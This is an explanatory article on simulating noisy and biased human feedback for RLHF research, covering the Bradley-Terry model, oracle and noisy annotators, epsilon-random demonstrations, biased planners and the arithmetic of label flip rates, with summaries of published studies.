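# Simulating noisy and biased human feedback with synthetic preference data

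## What a simulated annotator is and why researchers use one

A simulated annotator is a program that replaces a person in experiments on learning from human feedback. It receives two behaviours of a machine, or two answers from a language model, and returns a preference label that marks one as better. Developers normally collect these labels from people and use them to train robots, game-playing programs and chatbots, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a simulation, the experimenter fixes a scoring rule in advance, called the true reward, and so knows the right label for every pair. The experimenter can then make the program err by a chosen amount, or in a chosen direction, and measure how much worse the trained system performs.

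### Learning from comparisons

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the learner is doing as it acts. For many tasks, nobody knows how to define that number. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Their solution was to learn the reward from people's comparisons.

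The method runs three processes at the same time. A policy, the part of the system that chooses actions, plays a game or moves a simulated robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise its predicted reward. The software cuts clips of one to two seconds from the recorded behaviour and sends them in pairs to an annotator, who marks one clip as better, marks the two as equal, or declines to compare them. A neural network called the reward model trains on all the labels collected so far, and its scores become the predicted reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives essentially this loop as the generic RLHF algorithm. For a language model, the annotator compares two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model scores whole answers.

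Labels need to keep arriving while the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues used only labels from the beginning of training, the reward model captured just part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless identical volleys. For training of this kind, a simulated annotator therefore has to be a rule that can label any new pair on demand, rather than a fixed file of labels.

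### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn labels into scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how scores and choices hang together. Nearly all work in this area uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options, the chance that an annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. It gives 0.5 when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as A pulls ahead. Only the difference counts, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, points out: adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

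loss = −log σ(r(preferred option) − r(rejected option)).

Suppose a reward model scores answer A 1.5 and answer B 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is σ(1), or about 0.73. If the label favours A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31 (with natural logarithms). If it favours B, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31. Training on a label for A moves the two scores slightly further apart, and training on a label for B moves them closer together by a larger amount. Over many labels on pairs like this one, these changes cancel out when annotators choose A 73% of the time.

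The reward model infers the size of the gap between two responses from how often annotators disagree about which is better. If an annotator always chooses A, the labels show that A ranks higher but not by how much. The loss then keeps falling as the gap in scores grows, and that pair's labels set no limit on the gap.

The formula has two uses. In reward model training, it serves as an assumption about how annotators choose labels. It can also produce labels, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that it can be read as a description of how a noisy annotator generates answers. An experimenter who knows the true reward can put it into the formula, compute a probability for each pair and use that probability to draw a label at random.

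The simplest simulated annotator is an oracle, which always prefers the option with the higher true reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses an oracle to compare pairs of clips. The oracle adds up the true reward over all the steps of each clip and chooses the clip with the larger sum. *B-Pref* describes this as an unrealistic model of people, who make mistakes, so it adds several kinds of departure from the oracle, including a flip rate (the probability that a label is reversed). The oracle is still the natural baseline, because the experimenter can attribute any drop in performance relative to it to the added errors.

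### Why researchers replace people

The obvious reason to use a simulated annotator is cost, though the cost of human labels depends heavily on the task. Christiano and colleagues paid contractors who took three to five seconds to compare two clips on average, and put 5,000 labels at about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, which is less than a cent per label. Comparing two long answers from a modern chatbot costs much more. Lambert puts the price of one human preference, as of 2026, at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a language model costs less than $0.01.

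Buying human labels also involves work and delays that the price per label doesn't reflect. According to Lambert, a buyer must find a vendor, agree on detailed instructions and then receive weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and a contract of about $500,000 counts as small. Teams use the early batches largely for calibration and discard much of them. A university group testing whether its new training method copes with bad labels cannot work this way, but a simulated annotator can provide labels immediately.

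Repeatability seems to us as important a reason to use simulated annotators as money. In the 2017 experiments, each curve for the simulated robots was an average over five runs, except the curves for human feedback, which came from a single run. On one task, progress was irregular because a contractor had departed from the usual labelling schedule. On two others, an author gave the labels for lack of time. Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of their method one by one to see which mattered, using oracle labels throughout. With human labels, five runs of 700 labels would take 3,500 comparisons for one variant on one task, or three to five hours of a person's attention at the contractors' pace.

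Simulated annotators also make results easier to measure. Researchers can't inspect a person's reward function, so when a system trained on human labels behaves badly, it is hard to tell whether the labels were wrong or the training failed. When the true reward is known, they can score the finished policy directly. Lee and colleagues divide the policy's average true reward by the average that ordinary reinforcement learning reaches when it trains on the true reward. A value of 1 means that learning from labels did as well as learning from the true reward.

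Researchers still use simulated annotators because of these advantages. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning several conflicting objectives at once, uses scripted annotators for its main experiments and adds a small check with people. Two of the paper's own authors each gave 200 labels in under half an hour. Because both knew the task and the method well, *LEMUR* presents the check only as a sign that the method can work with human feedback.

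### Where the true reward comes from

Researchers mostly take a simulated annotator's scoring rule from the task itself, a large reward model, or the judgment of a language model.

A simulated annotator can use the task's own reward, such as the score in an Atari game or a formula based on distances, positions and speeds in a simulated robotics task. Christiano and colleagues hid these rewards from the learner but used them to run a "synthetic oracle" and to grade the result. This measures performance exactly with almost no effort, and it lets researchers compare human and simulated annotators on the same task. The two performed fairly similarly. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as oracle labels to equally efficient, depending on the robotics task, except on one robot, where they were clearly better. The human annotators had been told to favour clips in which that robot stood upright,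 which apparently helped it learn, so an oracle annotator does not set an upper limit on what feedback can achieve.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result, with an average score of 78.6 using scripted annotators and 75.5 using human ones across seven robotics datasets. Most of the gap comes from one walking dataset, where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8.

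Using a task's reward takes some care. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large motor forces from the robotics rewards, because a person watching a clip cannot see forces. They also stopped episodes from ending when a robot fell over, since the ending itself would have given the learner information about the goal. The larger limitation is that tasks with a ready-made score don't need human feedback. A few language tasks can also be scored automatically. A program can check whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or, in an example from Lambert, whether every sentence of a poem about a goldfish starts with the letter g. No such check exists for most of what people ask of a chatbot.

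Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a policy is optimised too hard against a reward model's score. This takes a great many labels, because the effects are small and many measurements are needed. Instead of collecting these labels from people, they took a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had already trained on human labels and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers to the same prompts, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They held back 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing, trained smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, and then optimised policies against the proxies.

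The gold model thus labels the training pairs and can then score the optimised policy's answers as often as the experimenter likes. This repeated scoring let Gao and colleagues plot the true reward throughout optimisation. The true reward rose at first, then fell as training continued to optimise the policy for the proxy's score, an effect known as over-optimisation.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which uses the same set-up, explains that the gold model is larger than the proxies to imitate real life, where human preferences are too complex for any finite network to capture fully. Labels that always follow the higher score discard the gold model's confidence under the Bradley-Terry model above, so Gao and colleagues had to rescale the proxies' scores after the experiments. They had also tried drawing labels at random in proportion to that confidence, but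 the results were noisier.

The set-up is weak because a gold model is itself an imperfect copy of human judgment. If annotators chose answers that only looked good, the gold model may have learned to prefer them too, and those answers will count as correct in the experiment. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They add that gold and proxy models may resemble each other more than either resembles a person, so the results might not carry over to real labels. We put considerable weight on that second worry because all their reward models shared the GPT-3 architecture.

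**A language model's judgment.** An experimenter can also describe a good answer in words and ask a capable language model which of two answers fits the description better. This requires no game score or trained reward model, and it works for nearly any task one can describe. However, the experimenter doesn't understand how the model scores the answers. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while data from language models has low noise and high bias. A judge with unknown biases is a poor standard for studying bias, because the experiment will treat the judge's own biases as the truth. A language model is more useful as a cheap annotator whose labels the experimenter checks against something else.

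### Where imperfection enters

Human input can go wrong in the behaviour that somebody demonstrates or that the annotator sees, or in the label. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes a case of each, in training that combined recorded human play with preference labels. In Breakout, a game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the human players never used the strong tactic of tunnelling behind the wall. Labels that the software derived automatically from their play made the trained policy worse because the demonstrations were not good enough, even though no annotator had made a mistake. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploration, results with human annotators were clearly worse than with an oracle, and the paper attributes this partly to the game's high sensitivity to labelling errors.

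A simulation can introduce faults in the behaviour and faults in the labels separately. The experimenter can degrade the behaviour by making a good policy occasionally take a random action, though the labels may still be correct. The experimenter can also leave the behaviour alone and reverse some of the labels, or bias them towards a feature such as length. Papers often use epsilon for both the probability of a random action and the probability of a reversed label, which invites confusion.

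The two places are also not fully independent. In a game that rarely awards points, two clips of aimless play may both earn zero, so an oracle annotator can only report a tie. Christiano and colleagues found ties useful to the reward model so long as they were not too common. But if the policy never does anything worth preferring, it can learn little from even a faultless annotator's labels.

### An example with quality and length

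The effect of errors is easier to follow in a small artificial example, where two answers to the same prompt, A and B, differ in quality and length. The quality gap, q, is A's quality minus B's, and the length gap, ℓ, is A's length minus B's. Both gaps are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of them lie between −1 and 1.

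The true reward is quality alone, so r(A) − r(B) = q. An oracle annotator therefore prefers A whenever q is above zero, regardless of ℓ. If q = 0.5, A is the better answer, and the oracle chooses it whether A is shorter (ℓ = −1.2) or longer (ℓ = +1.2).

A reward model for this example takes both gaps as inputs and learns a weight for each, so its predicted difference in reward is a·q + b·ℓ. In a correct reward model, a is positive and b is zero. Since the two gaps are independent, the longer answer is better in half of all pairs in the long run, and length does not help predict correct labels. With enough labels, any lasting weight on length must therefore come from the annotator.

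Gao and colleagues point out that in real answers, length may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be longer, and a reward model can then learn to prefer longer answers even from entirely correct labels. The example leaves out this correlation so that any learned preference for length comes only from the annotator's errors.

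## Generating imperfect behaviour with random actions

A program takes an epsilon-random action when, with probability epsilon, it picks an action uniformly at random instead of following its policy. Some researchers use such actions to give an annotator behaviours of graded quality to compare, from expert to very poor. Others use them to imitate a person who imperfectly demonstrates a task or corrects a robot. In both cases the labels can still be correct, so epsilon is not the rate at which labels are flipped.

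### The procedure and its arithmetic

The experimenter needs a policy, a simulated environment and a value of epsilon between 0 and 1. A run then goes as follows.

1. Put the environment in a starting state.
2. Compute the policy's action for the current state.
3. Draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1. If it is below epsilon, replace the policy's action with one drawn uniformly from all available actions. Otherwise keep the policy's action.
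4. Carry out the action, record it together with the state, and return to step 2 until the run ends.
5. Repeat for other values of epsilon, and store each run with the value that produced it.

The error rate can be lower than epsilon, because the random draw sometimes lands on the action that the policy would have chosen anyway. With |A| available actions, the executed action differs from the policy's choice with probability ε(|A| − 1)/|A|. If epsilon is 0.2, there are four actions, and the policy always picks the single best one, the simulated agent departs from the best action 0.2 × 3/4 = 15% of the time. With two actions, the figure is 10%. With continuous actions, such as motor torques, the random draw practically never matches the policy's choice, so the figure is 20%.

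Most policies already make mistakes of their own. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, extend the formula to this case. If the policy picks the best action with probability p, the noisy version picks some other action with probability

(1 − p)(1 − ε) + ε(|A| − 1)/|A|.

If a policy chooses the correct one of four actions with probability p = 0.8, and a uniformly random action replaces its choice with probability epsilon = 0.2, the error rate is 0.16 + 0.15 = 0.31. This is about twice the 0.15 error rate of a perfect policy with the same epsilon.

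Even with a small epsilon, most long runs contain at least one random action. The chance that a run of T steps contains none is (1 − ε)^T. With epsilon 0.05 and 50 steps, this is 0.95^50, or about 8%, and the average run contains two or three random actions. (With four actions, some of the random draws repeat the policy's choice, so about 15% of runs are indistinguishable from the policy's own.) How much these actions reduce the reward depends on the task. A robot arm can usually recover from one bad movement, while a walking robot that falls may earn no more reward in that run. The same epsilon can therefore produce a nearly competent agent in one environment and a useless one in another, which is a good reason to report the average true reward alongside each value of epsilon.

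### Runs of graded quality

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) built their preference data from runs of this kind. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward and ran it with epsilon at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They paired every run with every other and used the true reward to label each pair, so their annotator was an oracle. Sets of 40, 120 and 324 runs gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. Pairing produces many more labels with little extra work, but the largest set still contains only 324 examples of behaviour.

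The reward models fitted these labels well. On three robotics tasks with the largest data set, they ranked between 93% and 98% of unseen pairs correctly. The policies trained on them were nonetheless poor:

| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success, trained on the learned reward | Success, trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (move an arm's tip to a target) | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
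| Feeding (bring a spoon to a person's mouth) | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching (scratch a spot on a person's arm) | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models gave the failed policies higher scores than the successful ones, so the problem was not just that reinforcement learning had failed to find good behaviour. In Reacher, the training runs contained a slight correlation between fast-moving joints and high reward, and the arm trained on the learned reward folded up and spun. In Feeding, nearly all runs approached the mouth from the front, where the signed and absolute distances between spoon and mouth rank runs in much the same way. The reward model learned the signed distance, so the robot moved the spoon towards the mouth and on behind the person's head. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification. The model ranks familiar pairs correctly by relying on a feature that is only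 correlated with success, and it fails once a policy pushes that feature to values outside the data.

The accuracy figures could not have revealed the problem, because the test runs came from the same mixture of expert and random actions. Such a mixture ranges from skilled behaviour to flailing, but it will rarely contain a robot that competently pursues the wrong goal, such as spinning as fast as it can. A policy that optimises a slightly wrong reward behaves this way.

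Epsilon-random actions do not seem to be the only cause of these failures. A common alternative takes runs from checkpoints, which are copies of a policy saved at different points in its training. When Tien and colleagues compared the two on Reacher, random actions did as well as checkpoints or better. They also spent 50 rounds adding runs from the latest policy to the data, labelling them and retraining, but the misidentification seemed to persist. More labels raised the success rate in Feeding from 6% to 60% but left Itch Scratching at about 1%. Removing inputs that have no bearing on the true reward, such as joint speeds, did help in Reacher. Errors in the labels made the results worse, but the failures in the table occurred even with the oracle's faultless labels.

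Brown and colleagues' method, D-REX, labels preferences by noise level, without an annotator. It first trains a policy to copy the actions in a few unranked demonstrations, which is called behavioural cloning. It then runs this policy at several values of epsilon and labels each run as better than any run with more noise. D-REX trains a reward model on these pairs with a Bradley-Terry loss, then trains a new policy on the learned reward. The reasoning is that features are probably bad if they are more common in noisy runs, good if they are more common in clean runs, and unimportant if they are equally common in both.

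The results were strong for a method that uses no human labels and has no access to the true reward. Across two simulated robots and seven Atari games, the new policy outscored the best demonstration on every task except Pong, where it scored −9.5 against the demonstration's 14. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it scored 973 against the demonstration's 188. These scores somewhat overstate the method's typical performance because they come from the best of three training runs. The demonstrations also came from partly trained programs rather than from people.

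D-REX depends on performance falling as epsilon rises. Brown and colleagues show that the expected number of suboptimal actions rises with epsilon, assuming for simplicity that each state has one best action and that the visited states are independent. They also derive an upper bound on the loss in performance, and this bound grows with epsilon and with the square of the run's length. A rising bound doesn't guarantee a rising loss, so the support for the assumption is mainly empirical. In their plots, average performance fell almost steadily as epsilon rose in all nine tasks. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a competing method, objects that the assumption may not hold in more complex domains. For example, a copied policy might get stuck against a wall until a random action frees it. Even where average performance falls, a noisier run sometimes does better by luck, and D-REX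 then produces a label that contradicts the true reward. Tien and colleagues avoided this by generating runs with noise but labelling them with the true reward, and an experimenter who wants to control label errors separately should do the same.

### Random actions as a model of human mistakes

Epsilon-random actions are a less convincing model of how a person acts. They are independent of one another, they are as likely in an easy situation as in a hard one, and a disastrous action is as likely as a harmless one. People's mistakes are rarely like this. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student's actions that month were all sensible given the wrong estimate, but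 that one false belief produced a long series of errors in the same direction.

Independent noise almost never generates such a series. With epsilon 0.2 and four actions, the chance that ten given steps in a row all differ from the policy's choice is 0.15^10, or about six in a billion. Even then, the ten actions would generally point in different directions. A learner tested only against this kind of noise can succeed by averaging over many demonstrations, but averaging does not remove a mistake that most demonstrators share.

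A common refinement is Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the long-run reward that follows and β sets how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0 the choices are uniformly random, and as β grows they approach the best action. For two actions, the rule reduces to the Bradley-Terry model with the reward difference multiplied by β. Mistakes that lose a lot of reward are therefore rarer than mistakes that lose little, which is more plausible than a fixed epsilon. However, the simulated demonstrator still draws its mistakes independently at each step, so the rule cannot represent a persistent error like the student's wrong estimate.

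### Planners with a built-in bias

To simulate systematic mistakes, an experimenter can keep the goal fixed and distort the planning that turns it into actions. Shah and colleagues did this in a small grid world with rewarding and penalised squares, where each move could slip sideways. Their short-sighted planner looked only a few steps ahead and went to the nearest reward, missing a larger one further away. Their overconfident planner overestimated the chance that each move would have its most likely result, and took the shortest path along the edge of a penalised area. An underconfident planner made a long detour around penalties that it would probably never have hit.

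They also simulated people whose preferences change with time. Most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 some take the $100. A "naive" planner did not anticipate this change, so it passed close to a small reward on its way to a large one and stayed at the small one. A "sophisticated" planner anticipated the change and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid the small reward. Both planners had the same goal, and neither path looks like an optimal path with random steps mixed in. Shah and colleagues describe their over- and underconfident planners as simplifications, because real misjudgements of probability depend heavily on context.

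Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, made the approach systematic. They began with the Bellman equation, the standard formula for optimal planning:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The value V of a state s is what the best action a yields on average over the possible next states s′, counting the immediate reward r and the value of the next state, which a factor γ just below 1 discounts. A program applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle and then reads off the best action in each state. Changing one term gives a planner with one bias:

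- Lowering γ, or applying the formula only a few times, makes the planner short-sighted.
- Shifting probability towards outcomes with high value makes it optimistic, and shifting it the other way makes it pessimistic.
- Raising every probability to a power n and rescaling changes how much control the planner assumes. With a large n it plans as if the likeliest outcome were certain, and with n near 0 as if all possible outcomes were equally likely.
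- Multiplying losses by a constant makes it loss-averse.
- Replacing the maximum with a softer average gives Boltzmann rationality.

Each change has a numerical parameter, so the experimenter can set the strength of the bias as precisely as epsilon. Chan and colleagues say they simulated people instead of recruiting them because an experimenter can't assign a volunteer a single bias or look up the volunteer's true reward to check what the learner inferred.

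They tested the planners in 20 small random environments, with 64 possible reward functions in each, and measured how much probability a learner gave to the true reward function after watching the demonstrator. The learner knew which bias the demonstrator had and how strong it was. Their main finding was that every bias except the one based on loss aversion had at least one setting where the learner inferred the reward better than it did from a perfectly rational demonstrator. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

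The reason is that optimal behaviour can be the same under many different rewards. In one grid world, a rational planner always walked around a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, whether the smaller one was worth 1 or 0. A short-sighted planner went for the smaller reward only when it was worth 1, so a learner could infer that reward's value from the short-sighted planner's path but not from the rational planner's. A simulated driving task with four possible rewards showed the same pattern. When the simulated driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged between two other cars under all four rewards, and the learner gained almost no information about the true reward. When it planned three or five steps ahead, it overtook by leaving the road if the reward gave enough weight to speed, and merged otherwise.

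Random choice can be informative for a related reason, but only if its probability depends on the stakes. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems with a single state and two actions, a Boltzmann-rational policy identifies the reward completely, while a rational one reveals nothing about it. We can infer how much better one action is from how often the demonstrator picks the other, just as a reward model can learn the size of a preference from how often annotators disagree. An epsilon-random demonstrator choosing between two actions picks the worse one with probability ε/2 whether it is slightly worse or far worse, so we can infer which action is better but not by how much.

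These results describe what a learner could achieve with the right model of the demonstrator. A learner with the wrong model can do worse than one that ignores the demonstrations. Most of the evidence comes from very small environments, and the paper is presented as an analysis, not a practical algorithm. For someone building a simulator, the work still shows that a demonstrator's average score is a poor summary of its imperfection, because two demonstrators with the same score can differ greatly in how much a learner can infer from their behaviour.

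### Imperfection in six kinds of feedback

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback from a shared pool of behaviour. For each environment, they took four expert policies and sampled segments of up to 50 steps from 20 checkpoints. The behaviour varied in quality because it came from different stages of training, not because of random actions. They controlled the errors in all six kinds of feedback with a single noise level, which they varied from 0.1 to 3.0.

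| Type | What the simulator returns | How the noise enters |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10, by sorting the segment's total reward into ten equally wide bins | A random amount added to the score |
| Comparison | The segment with the higher total reward, skipping near-ties | Random amounts added to the totals before comparing |
| Demonstration | The best of several expert runs from a saved state | Random amounts added to the recorded states and actions |
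| Correction | A segment paired with a better expert run from the same state | Random amounts added to the totals, which can reverse the pair |
| Description | The average reward of a cluster of similar states and actions | A random amount added to the average |
| Descriptive preference | The cluster with the higher average reward, out of two | Random amounts added to the averages before comparing |

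The random amounts come from a bell curve cut off at the limits of the scale. For ratings, a noise level of 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of one point before the cut-off. Each feedback set contained 10,000 items. Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each type of feedback, then used each reward model to train a policy.

Without noise, some types of feedback matched the expert policies in three of the ten environments, and comparisons had no general advantage. Descriptions and descriptive preferences usually did best, though demonstrations did best on a simulated swimmer. As noise increased, the learned rewards generally became less like the true reward, and they worsened more for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions. Policies often degraded less than the reward models, and moderate noise occasionally improved them, particularly with corrections. Metz and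 colleagues suspect that noise mostly scrambles the order of near-identical pairs, so the model relies more on the clear ones. Like Tien and colleagues, they found that a reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well the resulting policy performed. On a simulated humanoid, for example, policies came close to the expert despite the low correlation.

The ranking of feedback types deserves some caution because it assumes, without human data, that a given noise level is equally severe for a rating, a demonstration and a description. The descriptions also give the learner accurate average rewards for 10,000 regions of the environment, and Metz and colleagues concede that such feedback would be difficult to collect from people.

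The noise in the demonstrations is the least realistic part of Metz and colleagues' simulated feedback. They added it to finished recordings instead of running a distorted policy, so an error at one step doesn't affect the next. A person who steers a robot off course has to continue from wherever it ends up, and even an epsilon-random demonstrator reproduces that. Metz and colleagues call their assumption simplistic and warn that their noisy comparisons may also understate human error. Noise added to the rewards mainly reverses preferences between options with similar rewards, but a person who clicks the wrong button or misunderstands the task can also get an easy comparison wrong.

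## Adding random errors to the labels

A simulated annotator with access to the true reward can label every pair correctly, so the experimenter has to decide how often it should make errors and on which pairs. The experimenter can specify this with a function e(A, B), the probability that the annotator labels the worse of A and B as preferred. The program computes the correct label from the true reward, draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1, and reverses the label if the number is below e(A, B). If e is 0 for every pair, the program is an oracle annotator. If e is 0.5 for every pair, each label is equally likely to be right or wrong.

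Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, let the chance of a wrong label depend only on the size of the reward gap between the two answers. They assume the chance of a correct label is at least one half and rises with the gap, because people find it hard to tell similar answers apart. Their model leaves out errors that depend on anything else about the pair, such as which answer is longer.

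### Three error functions

The simplest choice is a constant flip rate, e(A, B) = ε. At ε = 0.1 the annotator gets one label in ten wrong on average, whether the two options are nearly equal or far apart.

Another option is to simulate an annotator that answers uniformly at random with some probability and correctly the rest of the time. Half of the random answers are correct by chance, so 10% random answers produce only 5% wrong labels. For pairs with a clear winner, this is equivalent to flipping labels at a constant rate equal to half the rate of random answers. A paper that reports "10% noise" without saying whether it means random answers or flipped labels leaves the error rate uncertain by a factor of two.

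The remaining choice is to draw the label from the Bradley-Terry model, with a rationality constant β that multiplies the reward difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), which gives e(A, B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β|r(A) − r(B)|)).

This is the two-option form of Boltzmann rationality. The annotator mislabels close pairs often and clear pairs rarely:

| Reward gap | 10% flip rate | 10% random answers | Bradley-Terry, β = 1 | Bradley-Terry, β = 5 |
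|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 5% | 47.5% | 37.8% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 37.8% | 7.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 26.9% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 11.9% | below 0.01% |
| 4 | 10% | 5% | 1.8% | below 0.01% |

Two annotators with the same overall error rate can therefore make very different mistakes. In the example with quality and length, the quality gap follows a standard normal distribution, and an annotator with a β of about 5.3 mislabels 10% of all pairs. Roughly 92% of those errors fall on pairs with a gap below 0.5, which make up only 38% of the total. An annotator who instead flips 10% of labels at random makes 38% of their errors on these close pairs.

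The share of wrong labels that a given β produces depends on the scale and spread of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten, for example, has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. Sun and colleagues calculate that, for normally distributed rewards, 67.5%, 72.5%, 77.8% and 84.3% of labels are correct when β² times the variance is 1, 2, 4 and 10. These figures hold if the variance is that of the gap between two answers' rewards, but the paper's formula uses the variance of a single answer's reward, which is half as large, so 72.5% should go with the value 1. An experimenter who reports β should also report the share of wrong labels it produced.

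Sun and colleagues therefore suggest comparing answers to different prompts. Two answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, so the annotator mislabels many of these pairs. Comparing across prompts widens the average gap in quality and raises the share of correct labels, and in their simulations it also produced better reward models. However, the simulations use the same β for both kinds of comparison. A person might well find it harder to compare a good recipe with a mediocre poem than to compare two recipes, in which case some or all of the advantage would disappear.

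The logistic curve also has an interpretation in which nobody answers at random. Sun and colleagues suppose that each annotator has a fixed personal leaning for or against each answer and always chooses the answer that rates higher once those leanings are counted. If the differences between these leanings follow a logistic distribution across the population, a randomly drawn annotator chooses A with exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. (A normal distribution gives a similar curve, known as the Thurstone model.) One person asked the same question repeatedly would then always give the same label, so averaging out the leanings requires asking different people. A simulator that makes a new random draw for every query behaves like a crowd of annotators who each answer one question.

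### What a flip rate does to a preference

Suppose that before any flips, annotators prefer A to B with probability p. After flips, a label favours A if the annotator preferred A and the label stayed as it was, or if the annotator preferred B and the label got reversed. The new probability is

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If each label is flipped with probability ε, a preference p becomes p′, where p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). Flipping shrinks every preference's distance from one half by the same factor. At ε = 0.1, a preference of 80% becomes 74%. As long as ε is below 0.5, the response that was preferred more often still is. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the preference reverses.

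The price is that the same conclusion takes more labels. Suppose p is 0.55, and an experimenter collects n labels on the pair to find out which option people prefer. The share of labels for A varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n) when the probabilities are near one half. For the expected share to lie two standard deviations above one half, n has to be 1/(p′ − ½)², which grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)² compared with unflipped labels:

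| Flip rate | Factor | Labels needed when p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 625 |
| 25% | 4 | 1,600 |
| 40% | 25 | 10,000 |

The factor is larger for clear pairs, which needed few labels to begin with. With a 10% flip rate, the same calculation gives 2.6 times as many labels for a pair with p = 0.9, compared with 1.6 times for close pairs.

This arithmetic explains why random errors are often less harmful than their rate suggests, but it holds only under two conditions. First, the errors must be independent of the options' content. If the annotator flipped labels more often when the better answer was shorter, more labels would only reinforce the reward model's bias toward length. Second, the reward model must be able to fit the shrunken probabilities, which the standard Bradley-Terry loss cannot do when flips occur at a constant rate.

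In practice, the annotator usually labels each pair only once, so the averaging has to happen inside the reward model as it fits one function to many similar pairs. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), whose *RIME* method filters out suspect labels, cite evidence that deep networks learn general patterns first and fit the noise later. A large network trained for a long time on a few hundred labels may therefore memorise the wrong ones.

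How accurate the reward model must be depends on its use. Sun and colleagues argue that it only has to rank the options correctly, because any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best answer. This holds when a program generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It does not fully apply to a robot, whose policy maximises the sum of the rewards over many steps. If the learned reward ranks every step correctly but exaggerates some differences, the behaviour with the highest total can change.

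### Why constant flips do not fit the Bradley-Terry model

In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a wrong label falls towards zero as the reward gap grows. With a constant flip rate ε, it never falls below ε. Suppose answer A is better than B, B is better than C, and an annotator who would otherwise always be right has a 10% flip rate. The annotator then picks the better answer 90% of the time for all three pairs. To predict 90% for A against B, a reward model needs a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, and it needs the same gap between B and C. The gap between A and C is then about 4.4, so the model predicts that the annotator will pick A over C 98.8% of the time, when the actual rate is 90%.

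No set of scores can match all three figures. With equally many labels on each pair, the best compromise is a gap of about 1.6 between neighbours, which predicts 84% for the two neighbouring pairs and 96% for A against C. The order is right, but the spacing depends only on the flip rate, so the scores are equally spaced even if B's true reward is close to A's and C's is far lower.

A few wrong labels on easy pairs can also outweigh many correct ones in training. If the reward model scores A above B by 5, it already predicts the correct label with 99.3% confidence, so training on that label barely changes the model. A reversed label pulls the two scores together about 150 times as hard as the correct label pushes them apart.

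Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by changing what the reward model assumes about annotators. They fitted it as if a person had a 10% chance of answering uniformly at random, so that the predicted probability became

P(A preferred to B) = 0.05 + 0.9 · σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people have a constant probability of making an error, even when the difference in reward is extreme. With the change, the predicted probability stays between 5% and 95%. In the example with a gap of 5, a reversed label pulls the scores together about a ninth as strongly as before, because a random answer could explain the label. They adopted the change because early experiments suggested that it helped, but they did not test it separately when they removed parts of their method one by one.

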